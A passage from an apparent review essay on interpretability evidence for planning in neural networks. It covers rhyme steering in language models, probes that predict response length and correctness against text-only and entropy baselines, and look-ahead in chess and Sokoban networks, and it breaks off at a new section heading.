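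Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, usually about as often as the model rhymed correctly without steering. At the line break, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2 9B, but otherwise the two studies largely agree about where steering can change the rhyme.

They disagree mainly about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues define forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal word, and take successful steering as evidence of it. But a model could pass this test without planning if it wrote the second line one word at a time and used the first line to choose a rhyme only when it reached the rhyming position. Changing the hidden state at "fright" would then change the rhyme, because the model uses that state to choose it.

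Maar and colleagues therefore also require backward planning, in which the goal influences the words that lead up to it. In one of their couplets, the first line ends in "wing", and the model continues with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steer the model towards "-ight", it instead writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The wording changes at "bathed", four words before "light", and "golden" makes "light" a natural ending.

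To test whether the rest of a line leads up to a particular rhyme, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word again. If it does, the model should tend to restore the rhyme even without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance. When a line had been steered to a new rhyme, the models restored the new rhyme about as often as they restored the original rhyme in unsteered lines.

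This is better evidence than the change of rhyme alone, but topic may explain part of it. A first line that ends in "pain" is often about suffering, and staying on that topic makes certain endings to the second line more likely, whether or not the model encoded them in advance. The steering vector may also encode some of the meaning of "pain" and "rain" as well as their sound. Averaging over 85 first lines for each rhyme reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

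The same method worked for short answers to questions. Maar and colleagues used pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart", one of which takes "an" and the other "a". They steered at the question mark, from one answer towards the other. In all 23 models, this changed the noun and shifted the choice between "an" and "a" before it. The article depends on a word that comes after it, so this result fits Hanna and Ameisen's stricter definition of planning. It isn't conclusive, because a vector computed from questions that lead to "a heart" may push directly towards "a" without going through "heart". The noun also usually comes only one word after the article.

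In four examples from Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of steering's effect on how the line continued. The two heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line, but they influence word choice mostly towards the end of the second line. This is somewhere between planning and improvisation. The model seems to keep using the required rhyme as it writes, and this affects more than the final word, but it may not have chosen that word in advance.

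### "Rabbit" and "habit"

The best-known evidence that a language model plans a specific word comes from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) approximated the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network with 30 million units called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a particular word. The study included a couplet whose first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it. According to Jacopin, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

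Claude finished the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. When they injected a feature for "green", which does not rhyme with anything in the prompt, the line ended on "green". Across 25 poems, the model ended its line on the injected word 70% of the time. In the one poem where they compared positions, intervening worked only at the line break.

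Persistence does not easily explain these features, because neither "rabbit" nor "habit" is in the prompt to be copied. The "green" result also shows that the model was not simply looking back at the first line for a rhyme. But injecting a word shows only that the model can write towards a target once it has one. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that the model had formed a target on its own.

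The evidence is also limited to a few dozen poems and one proprietary model. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the upcoming rhyme in only about half the poems, so either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model does not always plan.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* repeated the carrot couplet test with Gemma-2-2B, which finished the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features that promote "habit" affected the output only just before the model wrote that word. Other features responded to the sounds in the first line and to words about compulsion, such as "had to". The researchers conclude that the model improvised.

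They count a feature as planning only if it promotes a later word and if suppressing it changes the very next token, changes at least one token on the way, and removes the later word. If the later word is already in the prompt, they label the case "can't say", because the feature might only reflect attention to the earlier occurrence. This rule is a simple control for persistence that covers repeated words but not repeated sounds.

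By the same criteria, Gemma-2-2B sometimes planned when it wrote code. In one task, it had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1. Just before the model wrote a comma after the list's name, a feature was already promoting the "1" that it would write eight tokens later. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, and it never wrote "1".

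This example is less clear-cut than the "rabbit" one. Once the bracket closes, there is no place left for the "1", so changing the next token almost automatically removes it. The feature might matter because it promotes the comma. The criteria can also miss real plans. A model that had selected a rhyme, but would start the line with "And" regardless, would fail because suppressing the plan would not change the next token.

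Jacopin also tried to reproduce the Claude result by injecting features into four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break made it appear at the start of the next line but had no further effect. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, injecting "around" made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines, including "Around the town, she went about." The line still rhymed with the previous one.

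A simple count of rhymes can make a failed injection look like a small success. In Jacopin's experiment, the number of lines ending with the "around" rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720 after the injection, but some of those lines merely repeated the injected word. Among lines that did not contain "around", the number fell from 17 to 0.

### Why the studies disagree

The five studies intervened in different ways and asked for different results:

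| Study | Models | Intervention | Required result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70B | Replace the hidden state at the line break | Another rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Add a rhyme vector at the last word or line break | Another rhyme, with a lead-up to it | All models at the last word; two sizes of Gemma at the line break |
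| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a word's feature at the line break | That exact word | 70% of 25 poems |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* | Gemma-2-2B | Suppress features for a later word | Changes to the next token, the lead-up and the later word | Not in the couplet; sometimes in code |
| Jacopin | Four models, up to 2.6B | Inject features or replace the hidden state at the line break | Another rhyme | None |

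Most of the apparent conflict comes from treating the last word of the first line and the line break as equivalent. At the last word, steering works in every model, but it would also work if the model improvised. At the line break, steering and patching work in few of the open models. Whether small models plan then depends on whether planning requires choosing a word in advance or only keeping track of the required rhyme.

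Claude 3.5 Haiku still differs from the small models. Size may explain part of the difference, since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning strengthens with scale in Qwen3 models. But size can't explain all of it, because Llama-3.1-70B makes almost no use of its line break, while the smaller Gemma-3-27B does use it. The difference in methods may also matter. Lindsey and colleagues found their features by tracing a finished line back to its causes. Jacopin searched for features that promote particular words, which tends to find features that write a word immediately. Jacopin's patching experiment avoids this problem, but it covers only one small model.

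A more direct test would keep the rhyme word the same. Many first lines can end in "fright", and the rest of the line may lead a model to prefer "night" or "light" at the end of the next one. A researcher could train a probe at the line break to predict which word the model will write, and compare it with a classifier that reads the text of the first line. The researcher could then patch the hidden state at the line break from a "night" case into a "light" case. Both hidden states would record "fright", so a copy of the rhyme word could not explain a change in the ending from "light" to "night".

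## Do probes that predict a whole answer beat a reader of the prompt?

Researchers also train probes to predict properties of a whole response, such as its length or whether it will be correct. No single word determines these properties, so a bigram model isn't much use as a baseline. But a reader can often predict them from the prompt alone, for example by guessing that a request for an essay will get a longer reply than a request for the capital of France.

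The control is a text-only baseline, a classifier that receives the prompt but not the hidden states and is trained on the same examples and labels as the probe. It might use the prompt's words, length, topic or source dataset. A common version uses TF-IDF, which counts the words in each prompt and gives more weight to words that few prompts contain.

### What the prompt gives away

Suppose a test set has equal numbers of school and competition maths problems, and a model answers them as follows:

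| | School | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 95% | 55% |
| Average length of answer | 100 tokens | 400 tokens |
| Standard deviation of length | 30 tokens | 100 tokens |

A text classifier can easily tell the two kinds of problem apart. If it predicts the average for each kind, its predictions correlate at 0.90 with the actual lengths and have an AUROC of 0.77 for correctness. Both scores would look impressive for a probe. But as with the easy and hard questions earlier, the classifier cannot tell two problems of the same kind apart.

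If a probe beats this classifier, the hidden states contain usable information that the classifier could not extract from the text. The network may have added something from its training, such as whether it has a fact stored. Or it may have organised what was already in the prompt, for instance by representing how many steps a problem needs. Neither means that it has planned its answer, just as an experienced teacher's guess about which exam questions a class will get wrong is not a plan for the students' answers.

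The margin also depends on how good the text classifier is. The hidden states cannot contain more information than the prompt, so some reader of the prompt will always match the probe, even if the only one that does is a second copy of the model. A researcher can therefore show only that the probe beats the readers they tried.

### Six properties of a response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested whether hidden states at the end of a prompt encode properties of the whole response. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, along with the base version of each, and six targets:

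| The model's task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Follow an instruction | Length of the response in tokens |
| Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Number of steps |
| Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals |
| Explain briefly, then pick an option | Which of five options |
| Analyse a hard question, then pick an option | Whether the choice is correct |
| Discuss a statement, then take a position | Whether the position matches the facts |

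Each probe was a small network with one hidden layer of 1 to 1,024 units. Dong and colleagues searched over layers and sizes and reported the best combination. For the chat models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. On the other four targets, where the classes were balanced, the probes beat random guessing. Within each family, probes scored better on larger models.

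The probes also worked, less accurately, on a different dataset for the same task. For example, a probe trained on the school problems of GSM8K still predicted the number of steps on the harder problems of MATH. Dong and colleagues conclude that the probes detect patterns specific to the task rather than to one dataset. This rules out a probe that memorises particular questions, but clues in the text can also transfer. A problem that mentions more quantities probably takes more steps in either dataset.

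The paper has no text-only baseline for any of the six targets, though the text could plausibly help predict each of them. For example, a story that opens beside a pond is more likely to feature a frog than a squirrel. In the multiple-choice task, the model may have the right option as soon as it has read the question, and a one-sentence explanation would rarely change it. In that case, a probe that decodes the option has found only the answer to the question, not a plan for the response.

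Dong and colleagues compare the length probe with the models' own estimates, which they got by prompting each model to predict its answer's length in tokens before writing it. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the real lengths, and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better. The researchers infer that the models encode more about their plans than they can report. But the probe was trained on many real lengths, while the base models received only a few examples and the chat models none. The real lengths also came from a separate run in which the prompts didn't request an estimate. A classifier trained on the prompts would have been a much stronger baseline.

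Dong and colleagues make one argument that could partly substitute for a text baseline. Scores were low in the first few layers and rose later, which they take as evidence of learned computation instead of "simple statistical correlations". However, the last token of a chat prompt usually belongs to a fixed template. In the earliest layers, its hidden state contains almost nothing about the question because attention hasn't yet brought that information in. The scores would rise in the same way if attention merely copied the prompt's length or topic to that position.

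Another problem is that the training data include hidden states from partway through the response, several tokens before the revealing word or the end of the response, as well as states from the end of the prompt. The paper does not make clear whether the main test scores include the mid-response states. If they do, the probe sometimes had access to most of the response.

When Dong and colleagues applied the probes throughout the response, accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and recovered towards the end. They suggest that the model outlines its response, then writes token by token, then returns to a clearer plan. But the extra examples may also explain this pattern, because probes trained mostly at the two ends of a response would probably do worst in the middle anyway.

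### Parity and other tasks along the chain of thought

If early hidden states encode the final answer, the reasoning in between might be unnecessary. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out that this is hard to reconcile with theoretical work showing that transformers cannot solve some problems without writing out intermediate steps. But they also cite several studies, including Afzal and colleagues (2025), in which the final answer could be predicted from the early stages of reasoning.

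Xu and colleagues' probe, Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state through a narrow network and then through the model's own output layer to get token probabilities. They trained versions of it to predict the final answer, the next eight tokens and the total length of the reasoning, and applied them along the whole chain of thought on 12 tasks. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks so that it would reason in a short, regular way and have the best chance of planning.

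The parity task asks whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Both models count through the sequence digit by digit. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the model's final answer just after the model had counted each of the last three digits, and the highest value after that:

| | Third-last digit | Second-last digit | Last digit | Highest afterwards |
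|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

With one digit left to count, the probe still performed at chance. In the paper's two examples, the target digit makes up 18 of 41 digits and 9 of 14, so the last digit changes the answer roughly half the time. This makes parity an unusually clean test for persistence, because a probe can't score well by decoding the count so far. The jump in accuracy at the last digit is not much of a forecast either, because by then the model has written the final count and a reader of the text could see whether it is odd.

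A text-only baseline would easily beat the probe on this task. A few lines of code that count the digits in the prompt would predict the 7B model's answer about 98% of the time, because the model is right that often. The prompt therefore contains nearly all the information about the answer, but the probe cannot extract any of it from the hidden states until the model has done the counting in writing.

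On easier tasks, by contrast, the probe's accuracy rose well above guessing within the first few tokens of reasoning. These tasks were CommonsenseQA, which has everyday questions, and MMLU, which has exam questions from 57 subjects. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a coarse gist of the answer. On almost every task, however, the early probe was less accurate than Qwen3-32B was when it had to answer immediately, without reasoning, even though they used the probe's best score among the initial positions.

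The model's immediate answer is a useful baseline because it shows what the model can do without reasoning. If the early hidden states contained the result of later reasoning, a good enough probe should be able to beat that baseline. On CommonsenseQA, a probe also had little to gain from predicting the reasoning, since Qwen3-32B is right 77.6% of the time without it and 82.3% with it. The comparison gives no reason to believe in a hidden plan, but it can't rule one out, because a narrow probe on one layer can extract less information than the rest of the network can.

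The gist is still useful. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the probe was confident within the first five tokens. The model skipped reasoning on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no parity problems, and its average accuracy over all tasks fell by only 0.03 points. A text classifier that recognised the type of task could also have kept the reasoning for parity problems, but it is less clear whether it could have picked which CommonsenseQA questions to skip reasoning on.

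### Predicting the length of the reasoning

Xu and colleagues' results on reasoning length show how a probe can seem to detect planning when it could be relying on the length of the input. For most tasks, the first hidden states predicted the length of the reasoning poorly. The two exceptions were Parity and Subsum, which asks for the largest sum a model can get from a list without using two neighbouring numbers. In both tasks, the model works through the input item by item, so a longer input leads to longer reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the high correlations on these tasks as evidence of a plan.

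Xu and colleagues contrast these tasks with Cycle, in which the model receives a shuffled list of links between points and must decide whether a path leads from one point to another. The model follows the links one at a time, so the length of its reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are. The probe predicted that length badly. They say the input-length shortcut does not apply to this task.

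That seems too strong. In half of the Cycle problems, all n links form one loop, and the distance between two random points on it is n/2 on average. In the other half, the links form two separate loops of n/2, and the model has to go all the way round one of them. The expected number of steps is n/2 in both cases, and n varies from 4 to 100, so the number of links alone should have a correlation of about 0.76 with the number of steps. If the probe did worse than that, it failed to use even the length of the prompt, and its result would be better evidence about the probe than about the model's foresight. Fitting the baseline, instead of only naming the shortcut, would have settled this.

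### Counting only the margin

Kazei counts only the margin by which a probe beats the best of four text baselines. The first baseline uses the prompt's words, the second uses numerical features of the text, the third adds the subject area to those features, and the fourth also adds a label for whether the question is well known, obscure or about recent events. The label makes the fourth baseline quite hard to beat, because Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of the recent ones.

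The probe for correctness on Qwen3-1.7B beat the best baseline by only 2.4 percentage points on Kazei's own questions, and was 2.5 points worse on the obscure questions alone. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test folds. Kazei's earlier result for refusals was better, which makes sense because refusing is the model's own behavior, while correctness also depends on facts about the world.

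The probe's lead was much larger for Llama 3.2 3B. On two public sets of trivia questions, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, it beat the best text baseline by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the leads were 4.4 and 9.6 points. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and its probe led by only 5.8 points on PopQA.

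Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and a refusal counts as incorrect, so the probe might only have predicted refusals. Kazei removed the refusals and still found leads of 20.8 and 17.7 points. On datasets they had not been trained on, the Llama probes kept 81% of their lead over always guessing the more common outcome, while the Qwen and Gemma probes lost all of theirs.

This is good evidence that Llama's hidden states help to predict its correctness. But Kazei's baselines don't fully account for a film's fame, because a classifier that counts words can use it only if the title appears in its training questions. A baseline that included a measure of fame, such as visits to the film's Wikipedia page, might close part of the gap. Fame would also transfer between datasets, but it would not explain why the Qwen and Gemma probes fail to transfer. Kazei suspects that the difference comes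 from a stage of Llama's training in which its developers taught it to refuse questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly.

In Mendi and Bent's study of when to speak in a conversation, a probe used before the model had reasoned barely beat a reader of the prompt. Its lead was no larger than the standard deviation of either score. They also tested a version of the model they had trained to decide without reasoning. At the end of the prompt, a probe on that version had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the reader of the prompt.

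This positive control shows that a probe at that position can find a decision when there is one, so the weak result for the reasoning model isn't just a failure of the method. However, it is an easy case because the decision is the next token. Mendi and Bent obtained the weak result on short, reconstructed conversations. On full conversations, the probe did find a modest signal beyond the text before the reasoning began.

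### Another model as the text reader

The baselines used by Kazei and by Mendi and Bent mostly count words. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, tried much stronger readers. They predicted whether a single step in a mathematical solution is important, rather than a property of the whole answer. A step counts as important if the model can't reach the right answer without it. Predicting this from the step's hidden states is a kind of forecast, because a step's importance depends on later steps the model has not yet written.

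They tested five reasoning models on equal numbers of important and removable steps, so guessing would be right half the time:

| What the classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, with the problem and all earlier steps as context | At least 80% |
| Hidden states for the step alone | 10 to 20 points lower |
| Word sequences, sentence embeddings, or a fine-tuned text encoder | In between |
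| The text, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 60% |

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the text alone is probably not enough to identify the important steps, since even Gemini, a strong reasoning model, does poorly with it. But Gemini had no labelled examples, while the probe was trained on many. The study also defines a step's importance by what happens when the researchers delete it, and Gemini may have used a more ordinary standard.

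Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They took solutions written by one model, ran them through a second model, and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states to predict which steps were important for the first. These probes were as accurate as probes on the first model's own hidden states. Probes on a second model with random weights were less accurate, but still above chance.

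Nikankin and colleagues take this to mean that different models represent importance in a similar way. The result also means that the text was sufficient after all. The second model received nothing from the first except its written solution, so its hidden states and the probe together form a very strong text-only baseline, which closes the gap completely.

The same test would help interpret probes that predict correctness. If Qwen's hidden states predicted Llama's mistakes as well as Llama's own did, the probe would probably be detecting questions that are hard for any model. If Llama's own states predicted them better, they would contain information specific to Llama, such as which facts it has stored. That would be much closer to what people usually mean when they say a model knows whether it will be right.

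### The model's own uncertainty

Even a probe that beats every reader of the text may only be detecting uncertainty that is already visible in the model's output. Before each token, the model assigns a probability p(w) to every possible next token w. The entropy of these probabilities,

H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w),

measures how undecided it is. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.08 bits. An output-entropy baseline predicts the outcome from this number. It requires running the model, but not reading its hidden states.

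In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared a probe with both kinds of baseline. They wrote physics problems in sets of four that differed only in an irrelevant detail. One problem asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the correct answer, 36 joules, every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell by about two-thirds when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

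The probe had to predict from hidden states at the end of the prompt whether a set of problems would show a drop of this kind, by a factor of at least 1.65. This is a narrower target than a whole answer, but the comparison is unusually thorough:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correctness | 0.766 |
| Probe trained on the target | 0.760 |
| Output entropy, fitted to the labels | 0.727 |
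| Comparing the outputs for two versions of the problem | 0.668 |
| Words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Words of the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Another language model as judge | 0.480 |

The probe clearly beats the words of the prompt, by 0.109, but it beats output entropy by only 0.033. To test the second difference, Mishra and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the problem sets and scored both predictors on each sample. The 95% interval runs from −0.074 to +0.141, so the probe may well be no better than the entropy. The comparison also slightly favours the probe, because they picked the best of 28 layers without nested selection.

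Results on other measures are mixed. The probe has the better Brier score (0.204 compared with 0.214), but it misses 71% of the sensitive sets and entropy misses 64% when both methods are allowed false alarms on 10% of the stable sets. In the additive comparison described by Hewitt and colleagues, adding the hidden states to a model that combines nine simple measurements, including entropy and prompt length, raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain again just includes zero.

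Much of the signal in the top row of the table may be problem difficulty, because a probe trained to predict correctness does as well at finding sensitive problems as the probe trained to find them. Mishra and colleagues removed the part of the score that correctness explained, and the AUROC fell only to 0.738. But when they held out whole areas of physics, they could not distinguish the probe's score from what shuffled labels gave.

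The comparison depends on how the entropy baseline is fitted. Xu and colleagues also predicted whether answers would be correct, using Tele-Lens's confidence at the five points in the reasoning where that confidence was highest. For their 7B model, this gave an average AUROC of 0.69 over nine tasks, compared with 0.58 for the output entropy averaged over the whole chain. But they did not fit the entropy to any labels, and most tokens in a chain are routine and dilute the average. For Qwen3-32B, using only the 100 most uncertain tokens raised the score from 0.72 to 0.75 for entropy and from 0.72 to 0.78 for perplexity, a related measure. The five points used for Tele-Lens also tended to lie near the end of the reasoning, where the text may already contain the answer.

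Small test sets make it hard to say whether probes beat the better baselines. Mishra and colleagues had 135 sets of problems. If the probe's true lead over entropy is 0.033, they would need about 1,400 sets for the interval to exclude zero, because an interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

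## Do networks represent moves and paths they have not taken?

In chess, everything that determines the best next moves is visible on the board. A probe that predicts future moves is therefore interesting only if it beats a simpler predictor given the same board.

### Two moves ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The engine normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the paper studies the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer that takes a position and assigns a probability to each legal move. It keeps a separate hidden state for each of the 64 squares.

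"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" looked inside the chess network Leela for the third move in the best line, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. The researchers kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles. In these, Leela gave each of the player's moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much smaller chess network gave each at most 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, because otherwise the third move would be unpredictable.

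The probe receives the square where the first move lands, which Leela's output reveals. It predicts where the third move will land by comparing that square's hidden state with those of the other squares. After layer 12 it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela and 1.6% for guessing among 64 squares.

As with any untrained baseline, the gap could arise because the trained network represents the current position more clearly. It probably represents which pieces attack which squares and where the king is exposed, and a probe could use this to guess where the decisive move will land. Jenner and colleagues did not test a probe on the raw board or on a list of attacked squares.

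Their filter partly makes up for this. In the filtered puzzles, the smaller network assigns the third move a probability of at most 10%, even when given the position after the first two moves, so ordinary rules of thumb would usually miss it. But that network was trained to play chess in general, while the probe was trained on about 15,700 of the filtered puzzles. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. A probe could learn what tends to follow a sacrifice. The missing baseline is a classifier trained on the same puzzles that receives only the board and the first move.

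The interventions are more convincing. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that altered Leela's top move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then patched the hidden state of one square from the changed board into the original run. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55.

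Even so, a square where a rook could give checkmate is a weak point in the current position, and the network might use it for that reason alone. Another experiment is harder to explain this way. Some of Leela's attention heads link squares that a knight could move between, and others do the same for bishops or rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, Jenner and colleagues cut the links that carry information out of h4 in the rook heads, except the link to the rook's current square. In 60% of the puzzles they tested, this lowered the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Cutting the same links in the heads for other pieces, or the links from a random square, had little effect. There is no rook on h4 yet, so the network appears to be using what a rook could do from there.

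### Longer lines and moves the network does not play

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to the fifth move and the seventh, which is the player's own move three turns later. The probes were less accurate for later moves. Their accuracy on the seventh move was low, but still higher than on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others. Probes could also predict where the opponent's moves would land, but patching those squares had no clear effect of its own.

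Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. Changing squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other, which suggests that it represents more than one line.

In Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the decoded moves belong to the line that the network is about to play. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which the winning move is Leela's top choice at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. They found the top choice at each layer by passing that layer's hidden states through the network's output stage.

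Repeating Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles gave similar results, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could decode the third move of the winning line, and patching that move's square made the winning first move less likely. A sacrifice is involved in 87% of these puzzles, and in 68% of them the network plays a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from its tendency toward safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

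The probe therefore isn't just working out the consequences of the move that the network finally plays. But it starts from the landing square of the winning first move. The network's output no longer supplies that square, so the researcher has to, which gives the probe a large hint. The network also came close to choosing the winning line in these puzzles, so they provide little evidence about lines that it never favoured.

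### Whole routes in Sokoban

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned by trial and error, without an explicit model of the game, and solves 97.3% of new levels. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and updates these numbers three times before each action.

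For every square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The predictions cover the rest of the episode, which can last up to 120 steps, so they have no fixed horizon.

Most squares never see another visit or push. A baseline probe that receives one square of the raw board answers "never" almost every time, and those answers are right 83% of the time for the agent's steps and 93% of the time for box pushes. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score. For each of the five answers, it combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of real cases that it finds, then averages over the answers with equal weight. Averaging the paper's scores for the five answers gives these results for the second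 layer:

| What the probe receives | Agent's steps | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Raw board, the square only | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Hidden states of a 3 × 3 block | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, the same 3 × 3 block | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Unlike the chess study, this one has a baseline that reads the raw board, but the baseline sees only one square at a time. It can tell whether the square contains a wall, a box, a target or the agent, which isn't enough to work out a route. The network's hidden state for that square has also received information from the rest of the board and from earlier steps. Even if the network merely copied a map of the surroundings into each square's 32 numbers, a probe trained on those numbers would probably beat this baseline.

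The baseline's score roughly doubled when the baseline received nine squares instead of one, and it kept rising with larger blocks, while the scores from hidden states barely changed. Bush and colleagues conclude that the network stores each prediction at the square it concerns, which seems right. But the hidden states' advantage over the baseline depends on how much of the board the baseline receives.

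Bush and colleagues gave a baseline the whole board for only one kind of target, the agent's action between one and ten steps ahead. The hidden states predicted this target only slightly better than the baseline did. Bush and colleagues infer that the agent doesn't plan by listing which action to take at each step. That may be true, but the gap may also be small because this baseline saw more of the board than the others did. Even a whole-board baseline is weak if it is linear, because a linear probe cannot compute a path around walls. A small convolutional network trained on the full board with the same labels would be a stronger baseline.

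In another experiment, Bush and colleagues kept the board fixed by making the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave the network 15 extra updates. The probes' scores rose over those updates. A probe that only read the board would score the same at the start and the end, so the improvement must come from the network's computation. Some of the improvement could come from information still spreading between squares, but three updates should be enough for that information to cross the board.

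### Changing the agent's route

Bush and colleagues also used the probes' weights to steer the agent. They built levels with a short and a long route and added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short one. To the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the appropriate direction. The intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
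|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's vectors | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe's vectors | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 32% | 31% | 4% |

The 200 levels of each type were rotated and mirrored versions of only 25 designs. The random vectors were similar in size to the probe's, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the results.

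However, the vector for "never" might mark a square as blocked, which would be information about the present. Interventions without this vector succeeded less often, especially those on the agent's own route. A further set of levels avoids this problem. In these, the agent has to push a box out of the way instead of onto the nearest target, because pushing it onto that target would block a corridor the agent needs later. The agent solved none of these levels without extra time. Adding only direction vectors, such as one for the later step into the corridor, let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

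The baselines can't show whether either network looks ahead, because neither study tested a baseline that uses the whole board well. The interventions are much stronger evidence that the networks do, and in Sokoban so is the improvement while the agent stands still.

### The path a language model rejects

The Sokoban probes predicted routes that the agent later took. Sion asked whether a language model represents the route it is about to reject. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had already reported that compressed hidden states keep some information about correct continuations that a model does not use, though that information might come straight from the prompt.

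In Sion's task, the prompt describes a small network of states with arbitrary labels. Action A leads down one branch and action B down another, with rewards at the ends of the branches. The model must choose the better action. Gemma-4-31B chose correctly in all 60 test cases with short branches and in 48 of 60 with longer ones, while three other models did little better than guessing. Sion recorded Gemma's hidden states just before its answer and tried to decode from them a state on the branch the model did not choose.

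Sion had to drop the first target, the last state on the unchosen branch, because it had the smallest reward printed in the prompt in all 300 pilot cases. A program could therefore find it by comparing numbers. The replacement was the second state on the same branch, in cases where each branch had four steps.

### A preregistered failure

The new target was one of six intermediate states, three on each branch. The cases came in pairs that shared the best action but differed in the unchosen branch, and the probe had to be right in both. Independent guesses would get both cases right in 1/36 of pairs, or 0.028. Sion fixed the probe and four baselines in advance, and the probe had to beat every baseline by a margin whose 95% interval excluded zero.

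On 293 new pairs, the probe scored 0.020, or about 6 pairs right. A baseline that received seven features of the text and the model's answer, A or B, scored 0.195, or about 57 pairs right, without tracing any paths. The probe did significantly beat one baseline, which used an average of the prompt's word vectors and got no pairs right.

This could mean that Gemma had no readable representation of the unchosen path, or that the probe was inadequate. Later tests suggested the probe was at fault. Simple linear probes could read the model's choice from the same hidden states with an accuracy of 0.97 to 1.00, and the difference in rewards with an accuracy of about 0.93. But Sion's probe had to match a hidden state to a label, and it represented each label by fixed word vectors that did not depend on the prompt. It could not even identify the first state on the *chosen* branch, whose label was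 printed next to the action. Running that check as a positive control before the main test would have exposed the problem.

### Reconstruction by elimination

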